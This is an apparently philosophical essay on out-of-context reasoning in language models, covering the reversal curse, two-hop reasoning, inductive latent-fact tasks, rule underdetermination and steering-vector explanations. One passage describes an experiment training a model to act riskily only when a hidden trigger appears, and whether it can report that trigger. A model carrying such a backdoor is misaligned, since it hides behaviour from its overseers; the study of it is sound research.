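During training, GPT-4o identified itself as Axolotl more often at first, but the frequency declined after the second round, apart from a brief spike, and by the sixth it was lower than before the training began. We might have expected it to keep rising if the model learned faster because it had worked out that it was supposed to be Axolotl. Its account of itself diverged from its behaviour. The paper suggests that the model may have been forgetting its earlier training.

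The paper offers two explanations for the successes. The model may infer a description of the behaviour from the replies and then look up which chatbot fits it, or training may have stored the name and the description so close together that activating one activates the other. Only the first would let the model say which chatbot would *not* have written the replies, or answer yes when asked whether the chatbot that wrote them has the name of an amphibian. These questions resemble Stich's test for beliefs, because answering them requires the model to combine what it learned with other information.

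### Learning "A is B" and missing "B is A"

A model that has learned that Daphne Barrington directed a certain film often fails to name her when asked who directed it, a failure known as the reversal curse. We would expect the model to succeed, since the answer is the same fact in a different order and hardly counts as a consequence.

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) used invented celebrities to test whether models can reverse a stated fact. According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), they had GPT-4 generate names and descriptions, then paired them at random. The training documents always put the name first for some celebrities, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and always put the description first for others. After fine-tuning, a model given the second half of a sentence was no more likely to produce the first half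 than any random word.

The likely reason is that ordinary training rewards a model for predicting later words from earlier ones. Learning to continue "Daphne Barrington is" doesn't require the model to link the film's title back to her. Models can usually reverse the statement when all of it is in the prompt, so they don't lack the concept of a director or the ability to reverse a sentence.

Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, say that the reversal curse persists even after training on trillions of tokens, because most facts appear rarely. They trained models on each text forwards and backwards, keeping units such as names intact, and these models did far better on reversed questions. The training objective also matters. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on a reversal task for GLM,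 a model that learns partly by filling gaps in text, and 0% for Llama. A different fine-tuning method raised Llama's score by about 70 percentage points.

The curse is therefore a limit of ordinary left-to-right training, not of neural networks in general. In 2025, Balesni, Korbak and Evans still kept related facts in their logical order to avoid it, and their paper, *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, cited evidence of it in both pretrained and fine-tuned models. Newer models may reverse more of the facts they know, if only because a larger corpus is more likely to state a fact in both orders. That would not show that they can reverse a fact their training data states in only one order.

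The paraphrases in the chatbot experiments may have helped partly because they varied the order of the name and the task. "Want German? Talk to Pangolin" puts the task first, so a model trained on both orders can recall either one from the other.

### Joining two new facts, or one new and one familiar

For their two-hop tests, Balesni, Korbak and Evans invented 693 sets of three names. In one set, Russ is married to Hay, who was born in a city called Showing. The researchers fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on both facts in every set, each worded in 30 ways. For 450 of the sets, the training data also included the combined question, such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", answered both with and without written steps. They then asked the models the combined question about the other 243 sets.

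The models recalled the separate facts perfectly and usually combined them correctly if they could write out the steps. Without written steps, their answers were no better than chance. In the two models that could be examined more closely, the right answer was no more probable than an answer taken from another question.

One possible cause is the order in which a network stores facts. Text passes through the network's layers in sequence, so a model that must identify Hay before looking up Hay's birthplace has to store the marriage in an earlier layer than the birthplace. But if facts ended up in random layers, the order would be right about half the time, and the models would have scored around 50%. The researchers tried forcing the marriages into earlier layers and the birthplaces into later ones, but accuracy stayed close to chance. They also trained a model to represent the spouse's name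 internally when it read a combined question, which it learned to do for the training questions but not for new ones.

Models scored above zero when the two facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. But success when the facts share a training document is weak evidence of reasoning, because the model can learn a direct association between Russ and Showing when both names appear in the same text.

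The result changed when one of the facts was familiar. The researchers taught Llama 3 8B invented facts about people, such as someone's favourite programming language, then asked questions that combined these with familiar facts, such as who created that language. The model recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the familiar ones, and correctly answered about 20% of the combined questions without writing out steps. If all the correct answers involved familiar facts that it could recall, it succeeded on a little under a third of the questions for which it could recall both facts. Shortcuts can't explain this, because the people were invented.

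Balesni, Korbak and Evans suggest that the models fail with two new facts because they learn "Hay" as an answer in one fact and as a starting point in the other, and may represent it differently in each role. They say they can't fully explain why one familiar fact makes such a difference. Pretraining text may use the name of a real programming language in so many ways that the model can use it equally well in both roles. Fine-tuning would then only have to connect a new person to knowledge that is already well organised.

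In Berglund and colleagues' experiment, the model answered questions about Latent's assistant in German. This result is harder to fit into the picture above because both facts in the experiment were new. However, the model already knew how to write German, whereas all it knew about Showing was that Hay was born there.

The high scores that Greenblatt found for Gemini 3 Pro in 2025, and the later gains by GPT-6 Astra, all involve facts known from pretraining. They don't show whether those models could combine two new facts learned separately.

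### What a missed consequence means

People also miss consequences of what they believe, as Stich conceded. Someone who has learned French only by reading it may know at once that *grenouille* means "frog" but be unable to think of the French word for frog. A man may know that his sister's birthday is on the 12th and that he has agreed to work late on the 12th, but not notice the clash until someone mentions both. We don't usually say that these people lack the beliefs, because they hold them but failed to retrieve or connect them at the right moment.

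We can tell because a small prompt is usually enough. The reader of French will recognise *grenouille* in a list, and the man will see the problem as soon as he looks at his calendar. The equivalent for a model is letting it write out its steps. Balesni, Korbak and Evans's models could answer the combined questions when they did this, so their failures without it are evidence about the limits of a single forward pass. Those failures are not good evidence that the models had failed to learn the facts or had rejected what follows from them.

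The reversal curse is more damaging. Written steps help the model with Russ because the question mentions Russ, so the model can start from his name. A question about who directed "A Journey Through Time" gives it nothing to start from if it stored the fact only under "Daphne Barrington". Asking it to choose the director from a list of names would be a fairer test of what it accepts than asking it to produce the name. But even if it chose correctly, what it learned would work more like a one-way link than a belief that two descriptions refer to the same person. It might still be committed to the consequences it can reach from Daphne's name.

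A defender of implicit commitment can accept this, since a commitment need not lead a model to every consequence. A much stronger objection would arise if a model generated the statement that Daphne directed the film and then, with that statement still in its context, named someone else as the director.

Relying on written steps to excuse the failures also has a problem. Once the model has written "Russ is married to Hay", it can reason from that sentence as if a user had supplied it. A model that stored separate sentences and was good at reasoning from its context window would do equally well. Success with written steps therefore shows that training left usable facts in the model, but not that those facts were connected before the model wrote them down. Llama 3 8B answered 20% of the questions without any steps, which is better evidence of a connection, though pretraining had supplied half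 of what it needed for those answers.

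## Inferring facts and functions that no document states

Balesni, Korbak and Evans trained their models on every invented fact that the models later had to combine. In the inductive experiments, the model has to infer a latent fact that none of its training documents states.

Treutlein and colleagues ran the founding experiments of this kind in 2024 on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and, for one task, Llama 3. Newer models have since replaced them all. Owain Evans, who had the idea for the project, says in the interview *Owain Evans on Situational Awareness and Out-Of-Context Reasoning* that he informally asked various alignment researchers beforehand whether models could do this, and that they said no for most of the results.

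### Five tasks and a baseline

All five tasks use the set-up described earlier, in which one process turns a latent fact *z* into training documents and another turns the same *z* into test questions. For example, if *z* is the function x + 14, each training document gives one input and its output, and a test question might ask for the function's definition.

| Task | Latent fact | One training document gives | A test question asks |
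|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | City 50337 is Paris | The city's distance from Sydney | Which country the city is in |
| Coins | A coin lands heads 70% of the time | The result of one flip | How much to bet on heads |
| Functions | A named function adds 14 | One input and its output | For a definition of the function |
| Mixture of functions | Outputs come from either x − 1 or 3x | Three inputs and outputs from one of the two | Which functions could have produced the outputs |
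| Parity | Eight variables each equal 0 or 1 | Whether a sum of several variables is odd or even | The value of one variable |

Each fine-tuning run covered several latent facts at once, such as five cities or 19 functions. The score on a question was the probability that the model gave the right answer. Except for some examples of adding and combining functions, the training data contained no questions like those in the tests.

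To interpret a score, we need to know how often the model would have given that answer anyway. The model before fine-tuning is often too weak a baseline, because it tends to refuse questions about a name it has never seen. So for most questions, the researchers kept the same target answer but swapped in a different name. To get a baseline for x + 14, they asked the fine-tuned model to define other functions from the same run and counted how often it answered x + 14. A model that had learned all 19 definitions, but not which name each one belonged to, would score about 1/19, or 5%, on both the real questions and the swapped ones.

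This baseline corrects for answers a model tends to give anyway, and for any effect fine-tuning has on all its answers alike, but not for partial knowledge. A model that had learned only that one function's outputs were slightly larger than its inputs would answer x + 14 more often for that function than for the others, and so beat the baseline without having learned the rule.

### How distances fix a city

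If a document gives the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as about 16,960 kilometres, the city must lie on a circle that crosses Britain, France, Algeria, Mali and the Atlantic. If a second document puts the city about 11,650 kilometres from Santiago, in Chile, it must also lie on a second circle. The two circles cross at only two points, one in Paris and the other in the ocean west of Scotland. The distance to Tokyo would show which point is correct, because Paris is about 9,700 kilometres from Tokyo and the point in the ocean is about 9,200.

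The distances in the real documents were less precise. Treutlein and colleagues shifted each one at random by up to 200 kilometres and rounded it to the nearest hundred, so that the model couldn't match it with a figure memorised in pretraining. But they compared each unknown city with 500 others, and the errors largely cancel over that many comparisons. They also left out all cities within 2,000 kilometres of the unknown one, so that short distances couldn't reveal the answer. Some documents gave compass directions instead of distances.

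The unknown cities were Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. After training on about 5,000 documents for each city, GPT-3.5 estimated distances to faraway cities not in the documents with an average error of 283 kilometres. It did worse on nearby cities, probably because it had not been trained on short distances. When asked which city a label stood for, it named the right one 56% of the time.

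On questions about food, the model gave the right answer an average probability of 57% among five options. The wrong options were dishes from neighbouring countries, so for Paris the model had to choose boeuf bourguignon over beef Wellington and a Dutch cheese soufflé. A vague association between the label and Europe wouldn't help. The question also requires two-hop reasoning, from the label to a country and then to its food.

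However, a standing instruction in both training and testing told the model that each label was a code for a real city, so it didn't have to infer this from the distances. The researchers also made the task easier by using only famous cities, because GPT-3.5 was strongly biased toward them. When the distances pointed to Ankara, it answered Istanbul, even if the documents included distances to nearby Turkish cities. It could tell Paris from London but had trouble telling Paris from a small city in France.

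The distances would let a careful geographer tell Paris from most small French cities, so the limit was in the model, not the evidence. GPT-3.5 seems to have picked the best match from a shortlist of famous cities rather than calculating a position and looking up what was there. That still goes beyond what any document said, but it is less impressive than the example of the circles suggests.

### Telling a 70% coin from an 80% coin

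Unlike a single distance, which narrows down where a city is, a single coin flip gives almost no information about the coin's bias. If one coin lands heads 70% of the time and another 80%, ten flips of each will give about seven and eight heads, and the 70% coin can easily land heads more often by chance.

To work out how many flips are enough, suppose that both kinds of coin are equally likely and that we choose 80% if we see at least τ heads. If H is the number of heads in *n* flips, our chance of being wrong is

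½ P(H ≥ τ | 0.7) + ½ P(H < τ | 0.8).

With 122 flips, we expect about 85 heads from the first coin and 98 from the second, though these totals typically vary by four or five. If we set τ at 92, we will be wrong just under 10% of the time. Treutlein and colleagues calculate that we need at least 122 flips to get the error below 10%, and 200 to get it below 5%.

Each training document reported one flip of one of four coins, with 1,500 documents per coin. Two coins were fair, one favoured heads, and one favoured tails to the same degree. The biased coins had a 70% bias for half of the models and an 80% bias for the other half. When asked which bias a coin had, every model leaned towards 80%, but the models trained on 80% coins leaned further. The researchers used the strength of this preference to correctly identify which bias 22 of the 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models had trained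 on.

The models had clearly learned something that takes over a hundred documents to establish, but only someone who compared many models could have detected this. Anyone who took the models' answers at face value would have been wrong about every model trained on a 70% coin.

The coins also show why success on the training task is weak evidence of inference. Training adjusts a model's probabilities to match what comes next in its documents, so a model that often sees heads after a coin's name will predict heads more often, without having concluded anything about the coin. (In fact the models overshot. For a coin that landed heads 80% of the time, all of them gave heads a probability above 90%, and the researchers don't know why.)

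In a better test, the model had to stake either 25 or 75 on heads, and would win or lose the amount it staked. No training document covered how much to stake, so a habit of predicting heads after the coin's name doesn't directly give the answer. GPT-3.5 did better than the baseline on questions that depended on which way a coin was biased, but couldn't tell biased coins from fair ones. GPT-4 did well on both tasks. Choosing a stake is also a small example of acting on a fact, which an implicit commitment requires.

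### Functions from single pairs of numbers

For the functions task, Treutlein and colleagues gave each of 19 simple functions a random six-letter name. About half of the 96,000 training documents showed one of these functions applied to a whole number from −99 to 98, and the result. On average, the model saw each input-output pair about 13 times. It could therefore have memorized this part of the training data as a table of about 3,800 entries without learning any of the functions.

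Such a table wouldn't show the model how to write a definition. GPT-3.5 could nevertheless write correct Python definitions for most of the simple functions, and the researchers checked each definition by running it. It struggled with functions that combined multiplication and addition, such as 3x + 2. Puzzlingly, it defined x − 1 correctly about 65% of the time but showed no sign of being able to define x + 5, often giving x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3 instead. It had apparently learned that the function added a small number but couldn't identify the number.

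The model could also invert functions. When asked which input makes one function output −76, it could answer −75, although in training the input always came before the output. If it had only stored a table from inputs to outputs, we would expect the reversal curse to prevent this. The researchers suggest that the curse doesn't apply here because the functions are simple and the model had already learned to invert them in pretraining. A model that has connected a name to "add 14" only has to subtract 14 to invert the function.

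To check whether GPT-3.5 was merely recognising functions it had met often in pretraining, the researchers repeated the experiment with additions and subtractions of numbers up to 1,000. The model could define and invert even x + 883, which it is unlikely to have seen often.

The function x − 1 is a cleaner example than x + 14 or x + 883, because the model saw it only in single pairs. For some functions in each run, including x + 14 and x + 883, the training data also contained sums of two functions and compositions, where one function is applied to the result of another. This gave the model extra practice with those functions, though not with defining them.

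The researchers included the extra documents to teach the model how to combine functions, so that they could test it on combinations of the other functions. The model beat the baseline by 20 percentage points when adding or subtracting the results of two functions, but by only 6 points when composing them. The difference makes sense if the model has to do everything in one forward pass. It can work out f(x) and g(x) at the same time before adding them, but to find f(g(x)) it needs the result of g before it can start on f. Balesni, Korbak and Evans's models had similar trouble combining two newly learned facts. These results are weak by Stich's test of how freely a state combines with others.

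### Unnamed functions and unknown variables

In the tasks described so far, each latent fact had a label, such as "City 50337", to which the model could attach what it learned. The label also indicated that there was something to learn about. Treutlein and colleagues removed the label in the mixture task. They chose two functions from a list of five. Each training document showed three inputs and the outputs one of these two functions gave for them, without naming the function. After training, the model had to pick out both functions from the list, and an answer counted as correct only if it included those two and no others.

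GPT-3.5 learned to predict the outputs almost perfectly but did poorly at picking out the functions, although it still beat the baseline. It also beat the baseline when asked how many functions there were, but that result is less convincing because the answer was always two and the researchers could compare the model only with an untrained one. Models can therefore learn a latent fact without a label, but much less reliably than with one. The test prompts also imitated the layout of the training documents, with the answers blanked out, so the layout may have served as a kind of label.

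The parity task is more like a logic puzzle. Four of the eight variables equalled 1 and four equalled 0. Each document reported whether a sum of four, five or six of them was odd or even. If A + B + C + D is even and A + B + C + D + E is odd, then E must be 1. GPT-3.5 gave the correct values an average probability of 80%, compared with 50% for guessing. It could also use the values in new settings, such as a short program that prints one word if a variable is 1 and another if it is 0.

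This task relies less on combining documents than it might seem to. The same variable could appear more than once in a sum, and two copies never affect whether the sum is odd or even. For instance, A + A + B + B + C is odd exactly when C is 1, so that document alone reveals C. By a simple count, this happens in about 18% of five-variable sums, or 6% of all documents if the three lengths were equally common. A model that learned to cancel pairs could have read some values from single documents.

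GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both attempted. It predicted the training data better than GPT-3.5 only on the locations task, so its advantage on the other tasks came from making better use of what it had learned. Llama 3 also beat the baseline on parity, but the version with 8 billion weights was better at stating the values directly than the version with 70 billion. We can't infer from these results how well the models of 2025 and 2026 would do on the five tasks. In 2024, the researchers thought that out-of-context reasoning was too unreliable to appear in situations that matter for safety, but they were judging the models of the time.

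### When the models made the inference

GPT-3.5 did worse when given up to 200 of the documents in its context window than it did after fine-tuning. Treutlein and colleagues took this as evidence that the fine-tuned models had learned the latent facts during training, rather than working them out from memorised documents when answering.

The model probably didn't do worse in context just because 200 documents are far fewer than fine-tuning used. It did hardly any better with 200 documents than with 10, and on the mixture task it did worse. For some tasks, 200 documents are also plenty, since three exact distances are enough to locate a city and 200 flips can tell a 70% coin from an 80% coin with 95% accuracy. The model seems to have been unable to use the evidence without writing out steps. GPT-4o, a stronger model, did better in context on the locations task but still did worse than models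 fine-tuned on the documents.

The argument has another weakness. The model that read the documents in context had not been fine-tuned, whereas the model it was meant to represent had trained on thousands of examples of the same kind of problem. That practice might have made the fine-tuned model better at drawing the inference when it answered. Researchers could check this by putting distances for a new label, such as "City 11111", in the fine-tuned model's context window. If it still couldn't identify the city, the argument would be much stronger.

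The argument also leaves out a third possibility, that the model learned something between the fact itself and the text of the documents. For example, to predict distances well, a model could store roughly where City 50337 lies on the globe and connect that position to Paris only when asked for the city's name. It would then do part of the inference during training and part when answering. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) offers a simpler account of such results, in which fine-tuning mainly adds a steering vector pushing the model towards a concept it already has.

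All of these possibilities fit the claim that training left more in the model than the wording of the documents. They differ in how much of the conclusion was already in the model before anyone asked a question.

### Many rules fit the same numbers

Suppose a model has been trained on the results of x + 14 for every whole number from −99 to 98. Every training document also fits an invented "switch function", which adds 14 to any number up to 98 and 15 to any larger number. The documents therefore imply x + 14 only if we have some reason to prefer it to the switch function.

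The American philosopher Nelson Goodman raised this problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He invented the word "grue", which applies to things examined before a certain time if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Until then, every emerald anyone has examined is both green and grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, although they imply different colors for emeralds examined later. Goodman answered that we should prefer "green" because it is "entrenched", meaning that people have used it successfully in many past predictions.

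Saul Kripke raised a related problem about meaning in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He imagined someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 and now works out that 68 + 57 is 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", which gives the same results as plus when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Her past answers fit both rules, but if she meant quus, she should have answered 5. Kripke argued that how she is disposed to answer doesn't settle the question either, because people are disposed to make mistakes, and what she would say doesn't establish what she ought to say.

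Experiments can partly address Goodman's problem. We can't show that x + 14 is the only rule that fits, but we can test how a model answers when the rules give different results. Treutlein and colleagues tested functions on about a hundred numbers on either side of the training range. A model that answers 164 when given 150 is not following the switch function, although it might be following a rival that switches at 200. Each new test rules out some rivals and leaves infinitely many others, but the remaining ones are increasingly contrived.

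Inversion is evidence against a one-way table, but it doesn't distinguish x + 14 from the switch function, because the test used the same range of numbers, where both functions have the same inverse.

Definitions are better evidence because a Python function that returns n + 14 covers every whole number, so it specifies x + 14 rather than the switch function or any rival that switches later. Kripke's sceptic might ask what the model means by "+", but Python's rules determine what the code does regardless. The definition might still not describe the rule that produces the model's other answers. In Quine's terms, it might fit those answers without guiding them.

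The evidence on whether the models' predictions agree with their own definitions is discouraging. In response to a reader's question, one of the researchers looked at a model trained on 1.75x. Outside the training range, 82% of its answers were correct, but some of the definitions it gave were 2x, 3.5x and even 15.72x, which matched its answers much less well than 1.75x did. Across all the models and functions, the correlation between accuracy outside the training range and accuracy in giving definitions was only about 0.16.

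If a single state carried the rule and produced both kinds of answer, we might expect a stronger link. The low figure doesn't rule out such a state, since a model could have the rule but struggle to state it, or make arithmetic slips on unfamiliar numbers. The researcher thought the wrong predictions looked more like noise or slips than like a different rule. This raises Kripke's problem again, because we can't call an answer a slip until we have decided which rule the model is following.

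Goodman's idea of entrenchment helps explain why the models succeeded as often as they did. Pretraining text contains a great deal of code that adds a constant to a number, and probably almost none that adds 14 to numbers up to 98 and 15 to larger ones. A model trained on such text will tend to infer the ordinary rule. The success with x + 883 suggests that this tendency covers addition in general, not just a few familiar sums. The same kind of tendency led GPT-3.5 to answer Istanbul instead of Ankara. The models did well partly because the researchers chose latent facts that pretraining had already made likely.

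Underdetermination limits what we can claim from a test. We have reasonable evidence that some models treat a made-up name as meaning "add 14" across several kinds of question about a limited range of numbers, but much less evidence that a single general rule underlies all their answers. If underdetermination prevented a model from having a rule, it would prevent people from having one too, so it doesn't count against language models in particular.

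### Accurate orbits without the law of gravitation

A model can also predict its training data very well without learning the rule that generated them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the kind of network used in most language models, on planetary orbits from 10 million simulated solar systems. It saw only the positions of the planets and their sun at regular intervals. It predicted the next positions with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit.

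Newton's law says that the gravitational force between a planet and its sun is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. If the model had organised its knowledge of orbits around this law, it should have needed only a few examples to learn to predict the force. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it on the true force at 1% of the points in the orbits of our own solar system and asked for the rest. Its predictions were poor.

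They then fine-tuned it on the size of the force in thousands of simulated solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples, and none was Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance.

A planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit, so a model can't work out the mass, or the size of the force that depends on it, from the planet's positions. To make the test fair, Vafa and colleagues included two force readings from each test system in the fine-tuning data, so that the model had to work out only the effect of distance. A simple method given the masses and positions recovered Newton's law in all five samples. The researchers conclude that the transformer had learned a collection of rules of thumb and applied different ones to different data.

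They found something similar with the board game Othello. Models trained on lists of moves nearly always chose legal ones. But when the researchers fine-tuned a model to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong in ways that left the set of legal moves unchanged, because it had kept only as much information about the board as it needed to predict the next move.

The demands of the training task can't fully explain why a language model found x + 14 when this transformer didn't find the law of gravitation, because neither task required finding the rule. A model can predict orbits without using forces, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler did when he described them as ellipses decades before Newton, and a language model can predict the outputs of x + 14 by memorising a table.

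More importantly, the models differed in their earlier training. GPT-3.5 had already been trained on text about Paris and addition, so it only had to connect a new name to each. The transformer had been trained only on coordinates, so it would have had to develop something like a concept of force from scratch. The two groups also tested different abilities. Treutlein and colleagues mostly asked about the latent fact directly, whereas Vafa and colleagues looked at how the model extended a small amount of new data.

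But prior knowledge isn't always enough. In a small further test, Vafa and colleagues gave three language models from 2025 (OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro) the positions of a planet, together with the size of the force at 10 of 450 points. The prompt didn't say that these numbers were forces. The models could reason in writing, and Newton's law is in any physics textbook, but most of their predictions for the other points were poor. This was in-context learning with very few examples, so it is weak evidence about what the models could have learned through training. But it suggests that a model may know a law without recognising data that follow it.

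Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that the design of the original experiment caused the failure. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token, so at the start of training two neighbouring bins were as unrelated to the model as two random words. Liu and colleagues found that the trained model had only partly learned which bins lay close together, so it could hardly work out distances, let alone forces.

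The researchers trained new transformers on ordinary coordinates, with some noise added to make the predictions more stable. They then used linear probes, which check whether a weighted sum of a network's internal values tracks some quantity. When a model's context held 100 past positions, the probes recovered the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.998, and the force less well, at about 0.9. When the context held only two, the probes recovered the force better, at about 0.999, than the ellipse, at about 0.9.

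We can see why two positions would push a model towards forces. If r(t) is the planet's position at time t and a(t) is its acceleration, which is proportional to the force, then over a short interval Δt

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt².

A model given only the last two positions needs the acceleration to predict the next one. Given 100 positions, it can fit an ellipse and continue the curve, which also gave better predictions.

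The experiment is a practical version of Goodman's problem, because Kepler's ellipses and Newton's law both fit the orbits. Which of them a model mostly encoded depended on how much of the past it had access to. However, a probe shows only that information is present in a network, not that the network uses it. Liu and colleagues also simplified the problem and did not repeat the fine-tuning test, so they haven't shown that their force-based model would pass it.

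In Treutlein and colleagues' experiments, pretraining seems to have favoured one of the many rules that fit, as the short context did here. The experiments don't settle how much the model then does with the rule. Vafa and colleagues suggest using their method to test whether facts inferred this way form part of a robust model of the world. For City 50337, researchers could fine-tune the model on an invented list of cities that includes Paris under its ordinary name, then ask whether City 50337 is on the list. If the model had recognised that both names refer to the same city, what it learned about one should carry over to the other without further training.

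## Whether fine-tuning creates the structure or finds it in the pretrained model

GPT-3.5 had information about French food before fine-tuning on documents about City 50337, so fine-tuning may only have selected existing knowledge. It may instead have created something the pretrained model lacked, such as a concept, a rule or a way of combining facts. To tell which, researchers have to look at what changed inside the model, limit what training can change, or study models with no earlier knowledge to select.

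Even if the structure came from pretraining, fine-tuning may have done more than attach a label to it. For example, a model might learn about Tokyo and about tigers in pretraining, then learn in fine-tuning that everyone who lives in Tokyo owns a tiger. Fine-tuning would have added a new rule connecting two concepts the model already had.

### How LoRA and steering vectors work

At each layer, a language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Much of a layer's work is multiplying these lists by tables of weights. Multiplying an input list x by a table W gives the output Wx.

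Full fine-tuning can change every number in W. LoRA, short for "low-rank adaptation", leaves W alone and trains two smaller tables, A and B, known together as an adapter. The output becomes

Wx + sBAx,

where s is a fixed scaling factor. A reduces x to a short list of r numbers, and B expands that list to full length again. If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million weights. With r = 64, A and B contain about half a million between them. The added part depends on x, so an adapter can affect different pieces of text differently.

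Adding a steering vector v changes a layer's output from Wx to Wx + v, where v is the same list of numbers for every input. Researchers can calculate v by comparing the model's activations on two kinds of text, or find it by training. A single fixed list has little room for separate facts about a city's food, language and rivers, so if adding v makes a model answer questions about all three, most of the information it uses must be in the unchanged weights.

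### The same direction on unrelated text

In July 2025, Atticus Wang, Joshua Engels and colleagues presented *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* at a workshop. They trained Google's Gemma 3 12B on four tasks from earlier papers. Two were the city and function tasks. In the third, the model learned to consistently choose either safe or risky options, then had to identify its own attitude to risk. In the fourth, it learned to take risks only when the prompt contained a trigger, then had to report that it had a trigger.

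Adapters on all layers almost completely failed the tests on cities and functions. Adapters on a single layer did better, perhaps because they were less prone to overfitting. The best layer was layer 2 for the function 3x + 2, layer 15 for Tokyo and layer 22 for risk.

The researchers then looked at what the single-layer adapters added to the activations. They took the last 20 tokens of a training example and the last 20 of a passage about Nelson's pursuit of the French and Spanish fleet before Trafalgar. They compared the 40 added vectors in pairs, using cosine similarity:

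cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a||b|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. On the three tasks checked, its absolute value was close to 1 for nearly all the pairs. An adapter with r = 64 can use 64 independent directions, but these adapters used essentially one, even on text about a naval campaign. The strength of the addition could still vary from token to token.

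Wang and colleagues tested whether that direction produced the behaviour by extracting it, removing the adapter and adding the direction to the model as a steering vector. On the function task, this reproduced much of the adapter's effect in the early layers, though the scores were lower and varied more between runs. Steering vectors trained from scratch matched or outperformed the adapters on every task except the one with the trigger. For cities and functions, the researchers added these vectors only where the made-up name appeared.

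They also checked which words scored highest for each direction, using the step that normally turns a model's final activations into token scores. The top ten for the safe direction included "cautious", "cautions", words for lowering or reducing in several languages, and the unrelated word "clarinet". The top results for the Tokyo direction included fragments such as "teger" and unrelated words such as "engender". The results for the function directions weren't interpretable either.

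Wang and colleagues hypothesize that the pretrained model already represents the concept and uses it in many tasks, and that training finds a vector that pushes the model towards this representation, from which the other abilities follow. They call the hypothesis "fuzzy", but one of their tests supports it well. They averaged the model's activations for a real name such as "London", subtracted those for the made-up name, and added the difference wherever the made-up name appeared. In early layers, this untrained vector also worked well on the test questions. Attaching a label to a concept the model already has is therefore enough to produce at least some of these results.

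It is less clear that training does the same thing. The trained vectors had very low cosine similarity to the calculated ones, and five training runs on the same function produced considerably different vectors. If the model had one direction for "divide by four" and training found it, we would expect the runs to produce similar vectors. The vectors may share a small useful component and differ in parts that have no effect, though nobody has shown that they share such a component. For example, if two vectors share a component of length 1 and each also has an unrelated component of length 3, their cosine similarity is only 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1.

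The trigger task shows how much the rest of the network can contribute. The researchers always added the same vector at the same position, yet the model took risks only when the trigger was present, with nearly perfect accuracy on new examples of the kind it had trained on. The vector probably changed what the model's attention picked up from earlier in the prompt. However, the model could not report that it had a trigger, and scored worse on this than before training. LoRA failed in the same way, so we can't tell from this task whether some out-of-context reasoning needs more than a steering vector.

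All this evidence comes from one model, and the clearest results come from adapters that could change only one layer, a restriction that may have favoured a simple solution. We can't assume that GPT-3.5 solved the original tasks in the same way, especially since it learned 19 functions in one run. A single constant vector couldn't give 19 names different meanings, so the model would have needed a different vector for each name.

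*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) applies the same extraction method to models that describe their own behaviour. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train steering vectors for written reasoning, which produced much of the improvement that full fine-tuning did. But their last-layer vector mainly made answers more likely to open with a word such as "To" or "Step". A steering vector can therefore work by changing word choice, without pointing to any concept. The Tokyo vector seems to do more, because the steered model could answer different kinds of questions about the city.

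### Training only the entry for a new word

Adding a vector at the made-up name is enough for some tasks, so training only that name's entry in the vocabulary might be enough too. This entry, called an embedding, is the list of numbers that represents a token before the first layer processes it. Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested the idea by adding new tokens to two models and training only those tokens' embeddings. They trained on yes-or-no questions about whether one token was smaller than, equal to, or a subset of another, and tested on questions whose answers followed logically from the training data.

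An earlier version of the paper, *Understanding the Logical Capabilities of Large Language Models via Out-of-Context Representation Learning*, gives detailed results for Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. When the training data on size stated only that each token was smaller than the next, Llama got 97% to 99% of longer comparisons right, but only 9% of questions about whether a token was smaller than itself. The high scores were misleading because the training data contained only true statements, and the model had learned to treat all comparisons as true.

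Adding false statements and other examples to the training data raised average accuracy across the three relations to 65% for Llama and 60% for Mistral, compared with a baseline of 49%. Llama was right 61% of the time when two tokens were two steps apart in the order, and 90% when they were nine steps apart. If it had worked through the chain one step at a time, the longer comparisons should have been harder. The pattern makes more sense if training gave each token a rough position in the order, so that the model confused nearby tokens but could easily tell distant ones apart.

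The embeddings support this explanation. When Shaki and colleagues averaged them over ten runs, the tokens lay in order around a circle, much like Llama's embeddings of ordinary numbers, though they couldn't see this pattern in single runs. They concluded that the core of the reasoning happens during training, as *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* suggests for some inductive tasks. On this view, training puts the tokens in order, and the model only has to compare two positions when it answers.

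One weakness is that the fuller training data also stated that later tokens were not smaller than earlier ones, including for tokens far apart. A model could have answered some of the test questions by reversing these statements, without chaining comparisons.

Changing a token's embedding can give a model more than new vocabulary, because the embedding is an input to the rest of the network, and the unchanged weights determine its effect. Giving a token a position in an order makes it "smaller" than another only if the model can already compare positions. Llama must have learned to do that in pretraining, but it learned the order of the new tokens in the later training. Learning that order is slightly more than learning new names for old concepts, although the model may have matched each token to a number it already knew.

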